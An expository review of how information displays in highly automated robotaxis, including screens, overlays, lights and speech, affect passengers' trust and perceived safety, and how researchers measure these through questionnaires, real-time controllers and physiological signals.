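# How information about the surroundings affects passengers' trust and perceived safety in highly automated vehicles

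## What a passenger cannot see and what the car can show

A highly automated vehicle does all the driving within its operating area, so the people inside do not need to take over. Riding in one is much like riding in a taxi, but without a driver to watch or question. Passengers cannot see the picture of the street that the vehicle's software builds from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). Designers therefore add situation awareness information, which is anything the vehicle presents, on a display or aloud, about its surroundings or its response to them. They hope this will increase passengers' trust and perceived safety. Trust here means a passenger's belief that the vehicle will do its job when the passenger is vulnerable and cannot be certain, and perceived safety means how safe, calm and relaxed the passenger feels.

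### Drivers, stand-by drivers and passengers

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for these vehicles and sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving. A level 1 system handles either the steering or the speed, and a level 2 system handles both, but the driver still watches the road and supervises. From level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on, including noticing other road users and responding to them.

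Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ mainly in what happens when something goes wrong. At level 3 a person, whom the standard calls a "fallback-ready user", must remain able to drive and must respond when the system signals that it needs help or when part of the vehicle obviously fails. A level 4 system needs no such person, because it can bring the vehicle to a low-risk state itself, for example by parking at the side of the road. It works only within set limits of place, speed or weather, whereas level 5 has no such limits. Level 4 limits can still be wide. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which the robotaxi company filed with California's transport regulator, covers driverless trips at any hour and in all rain and fog, but not when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

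SAE International's standard defines a passenger as someone with "no role in the operation of that vehicle". Even a person behind the wheel is a passenger while a level 4 motorway feature is on, and becomes a driver again when they switch it off. Some level 4 vehicles may invite a passenger to take the wheel, but SAE International does not count this as a request to intervene, because the vehicle can reach safety if the passenger ignores the invitation.

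This changes the purpose of a display. Information about the road prepares a fallback-ready user to drive, so researchers can judge it by how quickly and how well the person takes over. A robotaxi passenger cannot take over, and can usually only ask the car to pull over, call the operator's support staff, or decide never to ride again. Information for passengers is therefore useful only if it helps them understand the ride and feel at ease in it, and results from level 3 studies do not automatically apply to them.

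There are already many passengers of this kind. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports that the leading robotaxis have largely reached level 4. It lists services running in January 2026 in American cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco, in Wuhan, Shenzhen and other Chinese cities, and in Abu Dhabi. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had completed more than 20 million driverless trips by May 2026, according to its *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026).

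### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a crossing where a woman stands at the kerb, half hidden by a parked van. The passenger in the back has not noticed her. Before the car reaches the crossing, its software must recognise the people and objects around it, predict what they will do next, and choose where to drive. *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024) calls these tasks situation detection, situation prediction and trajectory planning.

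The first step is detection, in which the software has to pick the woman out from the van and the shopfront behind her, classify her as a pedestrian and locate her. One common technique is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel in a camera image to a category such as vehicle, pedestrian or traffic sign. A display can tint each category a different colour to show the passenger which parts of the scene the software has recognised and how it has classified them. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed participants an overlay with vehicles in blue, traffic signs in yellow, and pedestrians and cyclists in red. A simpler display could outline the woman or show her as a small figure on a map.

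At the prediction stage, the software estimates whether the woman will step out, and a display can show passengers this estimate. The same overlay placed a sign above each pedestrian's head: yellow if the software expected the person to cross, light blue if it expected them to stay on the kerb, and dark blue once they were crossing. Detection and prediction can fail separately. The software may label a cyclist as a pedestrian, a detection error, or it may correctly detect the woman but wrongly expect her to wait.

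Finally, the vehicle plans its path, in this case slowing down and stopping before the crossing. A display could draw this path as a line on the road that ends before the crossing, or show a message that the car is waiting for a pedestrian. This stage affects the passenger's body most directly because it determines when the car will brake. It is also harder to show in some experiments. Jansen and colleagues left it out of their three-day study because planning often relies on satellite positioning or lidar data, which their recorded street videos lacked.

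A passenger who sees only the planned path knows that the car will stop but has to guess why. If the display shows only that the car has detected the woman, the passenger can't be sure it will brake for her.

### Where the information can appear

The most familiar way to inform passengers is a screen in the centre of the cabin or in front of the rear seats. It can show a whole map of the surroundings, including traffic behind the car, but the passenger has to look away from the street and then match a figure on the map to a person outside.

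A windshield overlay (augmented reality) removes the need for this matching by drawing its graphics over the view of the road, so that the coloured shape appears to lie on the woman herself. The graphics have to line up with the view from the passenger's seat, and a poor fit is immediately visible. Researchers usually simulate such overlays by drawing them on a video or a virtual street. A head-up display only projects symbols or short texts into the forward view, without attaching them to objects.

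Lights convey less information, but passengers can notice them out of the corner of an eye. A row of LEDs can light up in the direction of a detected pedestrian, and diffuse cabin lighting can signal that the car is about to start, stop or change lanes. Sound and speech can reach passengers who are reading or have their eyes shut. A chime only draws attention, while speech can explain what the car is doing and why, but it interrupts whatever the passenger is doing. Jansen and colleagues also review research on tablets and a vibrating seat.

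### What robotaxis show their riders

Waymo's passenger screen is the best-documented example, partly because Ryan Powell, the company's head of user research and design, explained the thinking behind an early version. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from the first months of the Waymo One service in Arizona, describes a screen that shows what the car has detected and where it will drive. The car's path appears in green. Other vehicles are flat blue rectangles, and pedestrians and cyclists are moving figures made from lidar measurement points, detailed enough for a rider to see arms and legs move. A message area gives the reason for a stop, such as waiting for pedestrians to clear before a turn. The designers used sound sparingly, for moments that need explaining, such as sudden braking for something the passenger cannot see.

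During that period, Waymo also tried drawing nearby vehicles from lidar points. Because the laser reflects only from the sides that face the sensor, the vehicles looked half finished, and the designers feared that riders would doubt how well the technology perceived its surroundings. They switched to plain rectangles. This changed the impression the screen made but not the quality of the sensing, so a tidy picture is weak evidence of accurate detection.

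Waymo kept the view of surrounding traffic after its early service ended. In a slide presentation with crash figures through June 2025, it invited riders to follow what its driving system "sees" and the route the car is taking. Riders can also use the screens to start the trip, lock the doors, call support or ask the car to pull over. The screens show the arrival time and, if something interrupts the trip, instructions. According to Waymo's filing, the car warns riders on the screen and aloud if a cyclist approaches as they open the door.

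Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, lets riders see less information if they prefer. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens whose content depends on which seats are occupied, and a Calm Mode that dims a rider's screen and leaves very little trip information on it. Riders can also talk to a voice assistant, Google's Gemini, but it has no access to real-time driving data that could help it explain why the car has just braked. Riders are likely to ask about this, since Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warn newcomers that they may notice more sudden braking than they are used to.

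Other operators describe a similar range. The carmaker Lucid (2026) announced a robotaxi with Nuro and Uber in January 2026. According to the text carried by Inside Autonomous Vehicles, passengers will see a live view of what the vehicle detects and of its planned path, including when it yields to pedestrians, slows for traffic lights or changes lanes. Zoox's *Built for riders* mentions arrival time, location and route alongside music and air conditioning. Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026) lists trip progress, estimated arrival time, climate and entertainment for the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. These are short texts for customers or the press, so a feature they omit may still be on the screen.

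### How researchers test such displays

Almost every experiment on this subject compares rides with and without a piece of information, or compares two ways of presenting it. In a within-subjects study, each participant experiences every version. People differ a great deal in how readily they trust machines, and comparing each person with themselves removes much of that variation, so a few dozen participants can be enough. The weakness is that one ride can affect how participants judge the next. Someone who has just ridden with a helpful overlay may miss it on the next ride, even if they would not otherwise have noticed its absence. Researchers vary the order of the versions to spread this effect around, but that does not eliminate it. In a between-subjects study, each participant experiences only one version. This is closer to a real passenger's experience, since a passenger has no second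 display to compare with, but it takes many more participants to detect the same difference.

Most studies are cross-sectional, meaning here that they measure each participant in a single session. Longitudinal studies measure the same people over several sessions or days. In the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues, 50 participants watched videos of a simulated commute every morning and evening. Such a design can reveal change but may not show its cause. If trust rises between Monday and Wednesday, the display may be responsible, or people may have grown used to the car. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a comparison group that rides without the display.

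Studies also differ in setting. Online video studies are cheap and safe, and they let researchers recruit widely. Jansen and colleagues ran one with 76 participants and a second in which 22 people could upload street scenes they thought would be difficult for an automated vehicle. However, online participants sit at home and do not feel the braking or any danger. A driving simulator adds a cabin or a virtual-reality headset, sometimes on a moving platform, and lets the experimenter make the same pedestrian step into the road at the same moment for every participant. Rides in real vehicles involve real motion and consequences, but the experimenter loses that control.

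Many real-ride studies use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden human drives while the passenger believes, or is asked to imagine, that software is driving. Deng and He object that a hidden driver cannot reproduce the way an actual robotaxi drives. They interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities and drew on 22 rides of their own. Among other things, they found that riders thought the service was not transparent enough. Researchers can use such interviews to learn what information real passengers feel is missing, but not to measure how much difference a particular display would make.

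Two statistical terms recur in the results. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if, with a display that had no effect, a difference at least as large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. An effect size is the size of the difference. One common measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

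An invented example shows why effect size and significance both matter. Suppose passengers with a display rate their trust at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, passengers without it rate theirs at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1, so the effect size is 0.5. With 20 people in each group, this difference is not significant, because chance alone would produce one as large about 12 percent of the time. With 100 in each group, chance would produce the same difference less than 0.1 percent of the time. A small study that finds no significant difference may therefore mean that the display has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. In a very large study, even a difference too slight for any passenger to care about can be significant.

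### The argument for showing more

The hope behind these displays has a source in the theory of automation. Jansen and colleagues take from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on trust the suggestion that designers can make automation understandable by revealing its intermediate results, and detection and prediction are intermediate results in just this sense. Spelled out for a passenger, the argument has four steps:

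1. Passengers take in what the vehicle shows or announces, and so understand the scene better. They have more situation awareness, which means noticing what is around, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.
2. This better understanding raises their trust and their perceived safety.
3. The gain lasts over repeated rides.
4. The resulting trust fits what the vehicle can actually do.

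## Trust and perceived safety: two different things and how each is measured

Trust and perceived safety often rise together, as the second step of that argument assumes, but a display that raises one may not raise the other. A passenger can think a car drives well and still feel uneasy in it. Researchers measure trust and perceived safety with different instruments, so their choice of instrument can determine whether a display appears to work.

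### Trust as an attitude

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on trust in people, organisations and machines, Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. For a robotaxi passenger, the agent is the vehicle and the goal is to arrive unhurt. The passenger is vulnerable because a crash could injure her, and uncertain because she does not know whether the software has detected a pedestrian at the kerb.

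Lee and See deliberately call trust an attitude. In their sequence, beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour. A passenger may believe that robotaxis have a good record, feel favourably about letting one drive her, decide to book one and then get in. Trust is the favourable feeling. In ordinary speech it can also mean the belief that the vehicle will do its job, and most questionnaires allow that looser meaning. Any step in the sequence can also fail to lead to the next. Someone may trust the car but take the bus because it is cheaper, or ride in the car despite distrusting it because the last train has gone.

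A rival definition, by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), puts trust one step later, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See call it the most widely used definition in general trust research. It ends with the words "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". This suits a passenger better than a driver, since a passenger has almost no such ability.

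A passenger's trust in the car also depends on more than the current ride. In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed that trust in automation has three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Learned trust comes from knowledge of a particular system or experience with it. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, such as heavy rain or a crowded junction.

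Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, measured all three layers of trust in 70 people who watched recorded rides on a desktop screen. Before the rides, one group was told that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human-driven ones. Another group was told how many lives automation could save, and a third was told nothing about risk. The groups started with similar dispositional trust, but their learned trust differed sharply after the briefing, which accounted for about 43 percent of the variation between people.

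Everyone then watched one ride in which the car failed to get through a construction zone and another that went smoothly. Situational trust averaged about 3.4 out of 7 after the faulty ride and 5.2 after the smooth one. After these few minutes of watching the car, the researchers' briefing about such cars in general no longer made a significant difference. A display that passengers see during a single ride probably also acts mainly on situational trust, so a researcher who measures only general opinions of automation could miss its effect.

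Differences between people still affect trust. Schaefer and colleagues pooled studies of many kinds of automation in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). In correlational studies, trust was more closely related to features of the automation (a correlation of 0.41) than to features of the person (0.16). In studies that compared groups or conditions, the two had almost equal effects (0.53 for the automation and 0.49 for the person, on a scale much like Cohen's *d*).

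### Reliance, acceptance and comfort

Lee and See treat reliance as behaviour and trust as one of its causes. An operator relies on automation by switching it on and leaving it on, and researchers can count how often that happens. The count is an imperfect measure of trust because an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

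This count is not available for a robotaxi passenger. Once the car is moving, she depends on it whether she trusts it or not, so staying in her seat is not evidence either way. She makes most of her choices before and after the ride, when she decides whether to book, whether to book again, and whether she would send her child alone. Asking the car to pull over is a strong sign of distrust, but probably a rare one. She can also choose what to pay attention to during the ride. Reading or sleeping suggests trust, but people also read because they are bored, and they watch the street because they enjoy it.

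Acceptance is a person's willingness to use the service. It depends on trust, but also on the fare, the waiting time and the other transport available.

*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) describes comfort as a feeling of well-being that depends on things like smoothness, noise and vibration. Comfort can change without affecting trust. A passenger who feels sick from reading in a moving car is less comfortable, but her opinion of the car's driving stays the same. Similarly, a calm cabin or a display with soft lighting and tidy graphics may make the ride more pleasant without giving her a reason to trust the car more.

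### Feeling safe and being safe

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, treat trust as a matter of thought and perceived safety as a matter of feeling. They connect perceived safety with subjective feelings such as relaxation and with perceived risk, and propose that people relax because they first judge the car capable. They interviewed 103 drivers, not passengers, who used Tesla's partial automation, which requires the driver to supervise, but their distinction also applies to passengers.

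Perceived safety is distinct from perceived risk and anxiety. Perceived risk is a person's estimate of possible harm, which may be calm and deliberate. Anxiety is an emotion, and its cause may have little to do with crashes. A passenger may be anxious because the doors are locked, she is late for an interview, or a stranger is sitting next to her. Perceived risk and anxiety can each lower perceived safety, but a researcher cannot tell from a low score alone which one did.

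Actual crash risk is distinct from both trust and perceived safety, because it is a property of the vehicle and its surroundings that passengers cannot feel directly. In November 2026, Fortune reported on a Waymo analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Passengers cannot observe that difference on their own trips. A passenger who takes a few dozen trips will most likely see no injury crash in either kind of car, but she will notice a sudden stop or an odd pause at a junction. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* that people may perceive safe behaviour as dangerous if it is unusual and the vehicle does not communicate its intention well. A display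 that explains the stop could make such a passenger feel safer without changing the crash rate.

People can also feel safer than they are. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker warn that people who feel too safe with partial automation may take risks and respond too slowly when they need to intervene. Robotaxi passengers have no driving duties, but feeling too safe may lead them to make other dangerous choices, such as riding in a car that is less safe than they believe or not wearing a seat belt.

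### Two people who pull the concepts apart

A nervous flyer can trust the pilot and still not feel safe. When asked, he says without hesitation that she is highly trained and will land the plane, and he bought a ticket because he believes this. His palms still sweat when the plane shakes. Information about turbulence might calm him, but it could hardly raise his trust, which was already high.

A robotaxi rider who leans back, chats with a friend and has never considered whether the car is reliable can feel perfectly safe, but it is harder to say whether she trusts the car. On Lee and See's account, an attitude rests on beliefs, and she has hardly formed any. Her ease could itself be an attitude, picked up from other people who ride without fuss, or trust could require some sense of being vulnerable, which she lacks. Either way, she will give a rating if she is handed a trust questionnaire,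 but she will have to form an opinion of the car's reliability while filling it in.

The two cases show that trust and perceived safety can differ, but not how often they do. Thought and feeling are also hard to separate. Lee and See hold that trust itself has an emotional side, and they define an attitude as an "affective evaluation of beliefs". Avetisyan and colleagues found that feelings such as confidence and security statistically accounted for 47 percent of the effect of error-free driving on trust. This is consistent with feeling coming before trust, while Nordhoff and Hagenzieker propose the reverse. However, participants rated their emotions and trust together after each ride, so the data cannot establish which came first.

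### The questionnaires, item by item

Moritz Körber's *Trust in Automation* questionnaire, published in 2019, has 19 statements, which HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in an online collection of questionnaires about people and robots, lists in full. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Display studies often use only the two-item subscale for trust itself:

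- "I trust the system."
- "I can rely on the system."

The score is the average of the two answers. The remaining statements cover how competent, understandable and predictable the system is, the developers' intentions, and the person's familiarity with similar systems and general readiness to trust machines.

Researchers have good reason to keep these subscales apart. One of the statements about understanding is "I was able to understand why things happened", and a display that explains the car's behaviour should raise agreement with it almost by definition. If a researcher averaged all 19 answers, the average could rise because passengers understood more, even if they trusted the car no more. The higher average would then seem to confirm that understanding leads to trust, but only because it included the answers about understanding. *Bumpy Ride?* (2025), an experiment on using interfaces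 in moving vehicles, lists the understanding and trust subscales separately.

The older scale by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury (2000) has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, the person is suspicious of it, the person is wary of it, and its action will cause harm. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. Researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements before averaging, so a higher score means more trust.

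Some of these statements fit a car badly. A passenger may find it strange to rate a robotaxi's integrity, and someone can be very familiar with a system they distrust. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) also describes problems with how the scale was developed. Jian and colleagues did not define trust, and they tested single words but published whole statements without reporting how they turned the words into statements. The reviewers found that the scale met 46 percent of their criteria for good development, compared with 62 percent for Körber's. Körber did define trust, but the reviewers judged that the final items do not fully capture that definition.

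Both questionnaires treat trust as fairly general, whereas the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving measures it at one particular moment, such as during a left turn across traffic. Holthausen argues for a more specific measure in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* because different kinds of trust respond to different influences. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, covering whether they trusted the automation, whether they would have driven better themselves, whether it drove well enough for them to do something else, how risky the situation was, whether the vehicle made an unsafe judgement and whether it reacted appropriately. The scale suits studies that compare several traffic scenes. But the item on risk includes perceived risk in the trust score, and the comparison with one's own driving makes little sense to a passenger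 who has never held a licence.

Several display studies measure perceived safety with four word pairs from *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent* (Faas, Kao and Baumann, 2020): anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm, unsafe–safe and timid–confident. Respondents rate each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, and the score is the average of the four ratings. Faas and colleagues studied pedestrians who met self-driving vehicles. Unlike a passenger, a pedestrian can step back from the kerb, so whether the pairs work equally well for someone inside the car needs to be checked.

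Researchers do not always separate trust from perceived safety. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) calculated a trust score by adding a point for each positive statement a participant chose and subtracting one for each negative statement. One negative statement was "I don't feel safe in the car", so participants who chose it lost a point of trust for feeling unsafe. Avetisyan and colleagues included reliability in their measure of perceived risk, although many other researchers would count it towards trust.

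### Scoring one passenger

Suppose a passenger, Marta, takes her first robotaxi ride. The car drives well but brakes hard for a cyclist she had not seen. Afterwards she fills in Körber's two-item subscale and the four word pairs.

| Item | Scale | Marta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| I trust the system | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| I can rely on the system | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| **Trust score (average)** | 1 to 5 | **4.5** |
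| Anxious–relaxed | −3 to +3 | −2 |
| Agitated–calm | −3 to +3 | −1 |
| Unsafe–safe | −3 to +3 | +2 |
| Timid–confident | −3 to +3 | −1 |
| **Perceived safety score (average)** | −3 to +3 | **−0.5** |

Marta's trust is near the top of the scale, but her perceived safety is slightly below neutral. Her average of −0.5 combines answers that differ. She chose +2 on unsafe–safe because she thinks she was safe, but she was also tense. She judges the ride when she answers unsafe–safe and describes her state of mind when she answers anxious–relaxed.

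On Marta's next ride, a display shows her the cyclist before the car brakes. Suppose her answers on the first two pairs rise by two points each. Her perceived safety score rises from −0.5 to +0.5, but her trust score can rise by only half a point before it reaches the top of the scale. A study of passengers like Marta might find that the display improves perceived safety but has no significant effect on trust, partly because their trust scores had little room to rise (a ceiling effect).

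Comparing raw scores from different studies also requires care. A score of 4 is three quarters of the way up Körber's scale but in the middle of a scale from 1 to 7.

### Buttons, levers and knobs

A questionnaire after the ride gives one number for the whole trip. Marta's answers would not show whether she was uneasy for ten minutes or only for the three seconds when the car braked. Some researchers therefore have passengers report how they feel during the ride.

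In *When Three Share the Ride*, Morkute and colleagues (2026) put 36 people, aged 18 to 30, into a virtual-reality car in groups of three. Each group took four ten-minute rides, two driven by automation and two by a member of the group. Half the rides included a roadblock and an overturned car. In the others, the most urgent event was leaving a motorway. Participants held down a trigger on a hand controller whenever they lost trust and released it when their trust returned. The researchers measured loss of trust as the share of the ride for which participants held the trigger.

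On average, passengers held the trigger for 2.7 percent of the time, or about 16 seconds of a ten-minute ride. The share was highest, at 5.6 percent, when automation drove and nothing urgent happened. It fell to 2.5 percent in the automated rides with hazards, and to between 1.2 and 1.6 percent when a person drove. Morkute and colleagues suggest that passengers on an uneventful ride had more attention free to question the car. Missing information may also have contributed, since several groups complained in conversation about absent turn signals and one passenger asked why the car had stopped.

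Longer presses were associated with lower scores on a seven-item trust questionnaire, with a correlation of −0.41. The two measures therefore share about 17 percent of their variation, which suggests they are related, but far too weakly for one to replace the other. Morkute and colleagues state that they used only the automated rides, which would give 72 pairs of scores from 36 people, but the degrees of freedom they report correspond to 120 pairs, the number that adding the passengers' scores from the manual rides would give. Each person also contributed several scores, which makes the evidence look stronger than the number of people justifies.

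The meaning of a trigger press is also not entirely clear. Morkute and colleagues describe it in one place as a signal of changes in perceived safety and in another as a signal of lost trust. Participants sometimes discussed whether to press, so a press could reflect the group's view. Some who did not press sounded resigned rather than trusting. Because the researchers did not record the simulated car's movements, they could not match each press precisely to what the car had just done.

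Bhalla and colleagues measured discomfort with a hand-held lever, which can register degrees of unease that an on/off trigger cannot. In a stationary simulator, 31 people squeezed the lever harder as their discomfort grew, on a scale from 0 to 100. At set points during two automated drives, they also rated their trust from 1 to 10 on a screen. These trust ratings agreed well with scores on Körber's trust subscale afterwards, with correlations of 0.73 for the first drive and 0.64 for the second. Discomfort and trust were negatively correlated, strongly in the first drive (−0.73) and almost perfectly in the second (−0.97).

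Trust and perceived safety can correlate like this and still be different things, because people can give matching answers about both when the ride gives them no reason to answer differently. Most participants reported high trust and little discomfort throughout, and few if any may have resembled the nervous flyer. They also rated both within the same few minutes, which could have encouraged them to keep their answers consistent.

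van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, used a knob that 32 people turned between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable) in a moving simulator. The car took a corner and braked for a stop sign, calmly on some runs and more forcefully on others, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Comfort fell during cornering and braking and recovered afterwards. On its own that could be a purely physical reaction to being pushed around in the seat.

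Comparing the drives with and without a pedestrian crossing helps to separate the explanations. The pedestrian made no difference to comfort when the driving was calm, but doubled the loss of comfort when it was forceful. Because the braking within each driving style was the same with or without the pedestrian, the additional discomfort probably came from the thought of what might happen to the pedestrian. A comfort knob can therefore pick up perceived risk if the experiment holds the motion constant.

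With all these devices, passengers who must keep reporting their unease also keep checking for it, which may make them more uneasy than they would be on an ordinary ride.

### Signals from the body

Sensors collect data without requiring passengers to report how they feel. Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become active, which people cannot control at will. Heart rate and its variability change with stress and effort, but researchers need a longer stretch of data to measure them well, so these measures can miss a brief fright. Eye trackers record where someone looks, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are.

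These signals mostly reflect arousal, the body's general level of activation. Van Elburg and colleagues note that skin conductance reacts in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. A display makes the cause even harder to identify. If an overlay fills the windshield with coloured shapes and a passenger's skin conductance rises, she may be frightened by what she now sees, or just busy taking it in. Excitement on a first ride could have the same effect.

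Physiological sensors do not always give consistent results. Avetisyan and colleagues found that heart rate was significantly higher during the faulty ride than the smooth one, but skin conductance did not differ significantly. Watching a screen at a desk may be too mild an experience to make people sweat. The questionnaires showed a far clearer difference between the two rides than either signal did.

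Facial expressions could be more informative than measures of arousal, because software can label them as specific emotions such as fear or surprise. Van Elburg and colleagues were able to analyse the faces of 24 participants. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Of the nine who did react, the software labelled eight as happy and four as surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression. People may smile when they are startled or relieved, and a passenger sitting alone has little reason to show any expression.

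Combining signals in a statistical model sometimes gives better results. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network on skin conductance and the vehicle's motion, and its estimates correlated well with the perceived risk that people reported. The motion data may explain part of this, since hard braking predicts discomfort even without skin measurements. Bhalla and colleagues trained models on heart rate, gaze and facial expression, of which heart rate contributed least. Their best model predicted the correct trust rating out of ten in 94 percent of cases.

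That 94 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the model worked on ten-second windows that started a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows were nearly identical. If some were used for training and their neighbours for testing, the model could score well simply because the test data closely matched the training data. A fairer test would use passengers whose data had not been used in training. For discomfort, the best model explained only about 17 percent of the variation.

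Researchers often take frequent glances at the road as a sign of low trust, although Morkute and colleagues note that studies have found inconsistent correlations between the two. If the car has a screen, a worried passenger may check on the driving by looking at it, and a researcher who counted only glances at the road would wrongly conclude that the passenger had relaxed.

### How much weight a score can bear

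A two-item scale is less reliable than a longer one made of similar items. Each answer contains some random error, for example when a passenger hesitates between 3 and 4 and ticks one, and averaging more answers reduces that error. The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. If *k* items correlate with each other at *r*, the reliability of their average is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where 1 would mean no random error. With an assumed correlation of 0.6, two items reach 0.75, four reach 0.86 and six reach 0.90. Lower reliability makes the difference between a ride with a display and one without harder to detect, so a study with a two-item scale needs more participants to find the same effect. The advantage of two items is that passengers can answer them after every ride without losing patience.

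Adding items to a questionnaire does not help if they measure the wrong thing. The trust questionnaire that Morkute and colleagues used had very high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 or more out of 1), which means that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. They would do the same if all the statements measured a general liking for the car rather than trust.

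Mood and expectation can also change participants' answers. Before the last four runs in their simulator, van Elburg and colleagues told participants in one sentence that the car might now hit a pedestrian, although the runs were the same as before. One participant then found the forceful driving style more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that nothing had changed. Experimenters who introduce a display as a safety feature risk making the ride feel safer through that description alone.

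Wording can cause a subtler problem, because participants may interpret the same question differently over time. Bhalla and colleagues asked people before and after their drives how familiar they were with similar automated systems. The average answer fell from 2.5 to 2.1 on the five-point scale, even though participants had just spent more than twenty minutes in an automated car. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that participants had come to interpret "similar system" differently. The meaning of "I can rely on the system" may shift in the same way, from an expectation on the first ride that the car will not crash to an expectation by the tenth that it will arrive on time.

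Even a perfectly reliable score would measure only how much someone trusts the car. Walker et al. (2023) stress that trust is a psychological construct, not simply a measure of a system's reliability. Marta could give her 4.5 to a car with an excellent record or to one that regularly fails to detect cyclists at dusk. Researchers have to compare her answers with how the car drives to find out whether her trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the car can do.

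## Situation awareness in someone who is not driving

The argument for showing passengers more information about the surroundings starts with the claim that they absorb it and understand the scene better as a result. To test this claim, researchers must measure what passengers know about the scene. Their methods come mostly from aviation and other settings where people have tasks to perform, and are less suited to someone who is only riding.

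### Perceive, understand, anticipate

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley published the model of situation awareness that most researchers still use. It has three levels: a person perceives what is around her, understands what it means and anticipates what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews of measurement methods, and all 14 referred to Endsley's definition.

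In the earlier example, a robotaxi approaches a crossing where a woman stands at the kerb, partly behind a van. The passenger first perceives the woman, then understands that she wants to cross and that the car has to give way, and then anticipates that the car will brake in the next few seconds. A mistake at one of these levels carries over to the next. If the passenger sees the woman clearly but thinks she is waiting for a bus, the braking will come as a surprise.

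A display can help at every level. An outline can help the passenger notice the woman, a message can help them understand the stop, and a sign above her head can help them anticipate it. But the passenger still has to look at the display, work out what the symbol means and connect it with what the car is about to do.

Critics of the model, whose objections Moens and colleagues summarise, argue that its three levels oversimplify a continuous process. People's expectations guide where they look, and what they see then changes their expectations. For example, a passenger who knows there is a school nearby will watch the pavement for children. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* raises the same doubt about driving in particular. Researchers who only want to evaluate a display can still use the levels to ask a passenger what she saw, what she thought it meant and what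 she expected to happen.

### What awareness is for when nobody can take over

Drivers need situation awareness to act. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. A robotaxi passenger has no such task to perform, so awareness has to be useful in some other way.

Situation awareness can reassure a passenger. If she knows that the car has stopped for a pedestrian, she need not wonder whether it has broken down. She can also use it to check on the car, for example to see whether it is heading for the right address. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (Colley, Aescht and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier focus groups in which people with impaired vision worried that a car might take them to the wrong place without their noticing. A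 sighted passenger absorbed in her phone could also fail to notice.

Passengers also need situation awareness when they get out of the car, so that they know which side is clear and whether a cyclist is coming. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, the fullest version of the spoken information described what was around the parked car and where passengers could step out.

These uses call for different information at different times. To check the destination, a passenger needs to know the route but not where the pedestrians are. To get out safely, she needs to know about the kerb, but only in the last half minute. In between, she can ignore the traffic without losing anything. So although more awareness is generally better for a driver, it is not always better for a passenger, and a high awareness score is a good result only if she had some use for what she knew.

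### The road and the car's picture of it

A passenger can be aware of both the street and what the car has detected there. She can see the street through the window, but she relies on the car to display or announce what it has detected, although she can sometimes infer this from how it slows down.

A passenger who has seen a pedestrian at the kerb has good awareness of the road, but this may make her more nervous if she does not know whether the car has detected the pedestrian too. A passenger who sees a pedestrian symbol on the screen without looking up knows what the car has detected, but she cannot tell whether the symbol is in the right place or whether a second pedestrian is missing. To check the car's perception, a passenger needs both kinds of awareness so that she can compare them.

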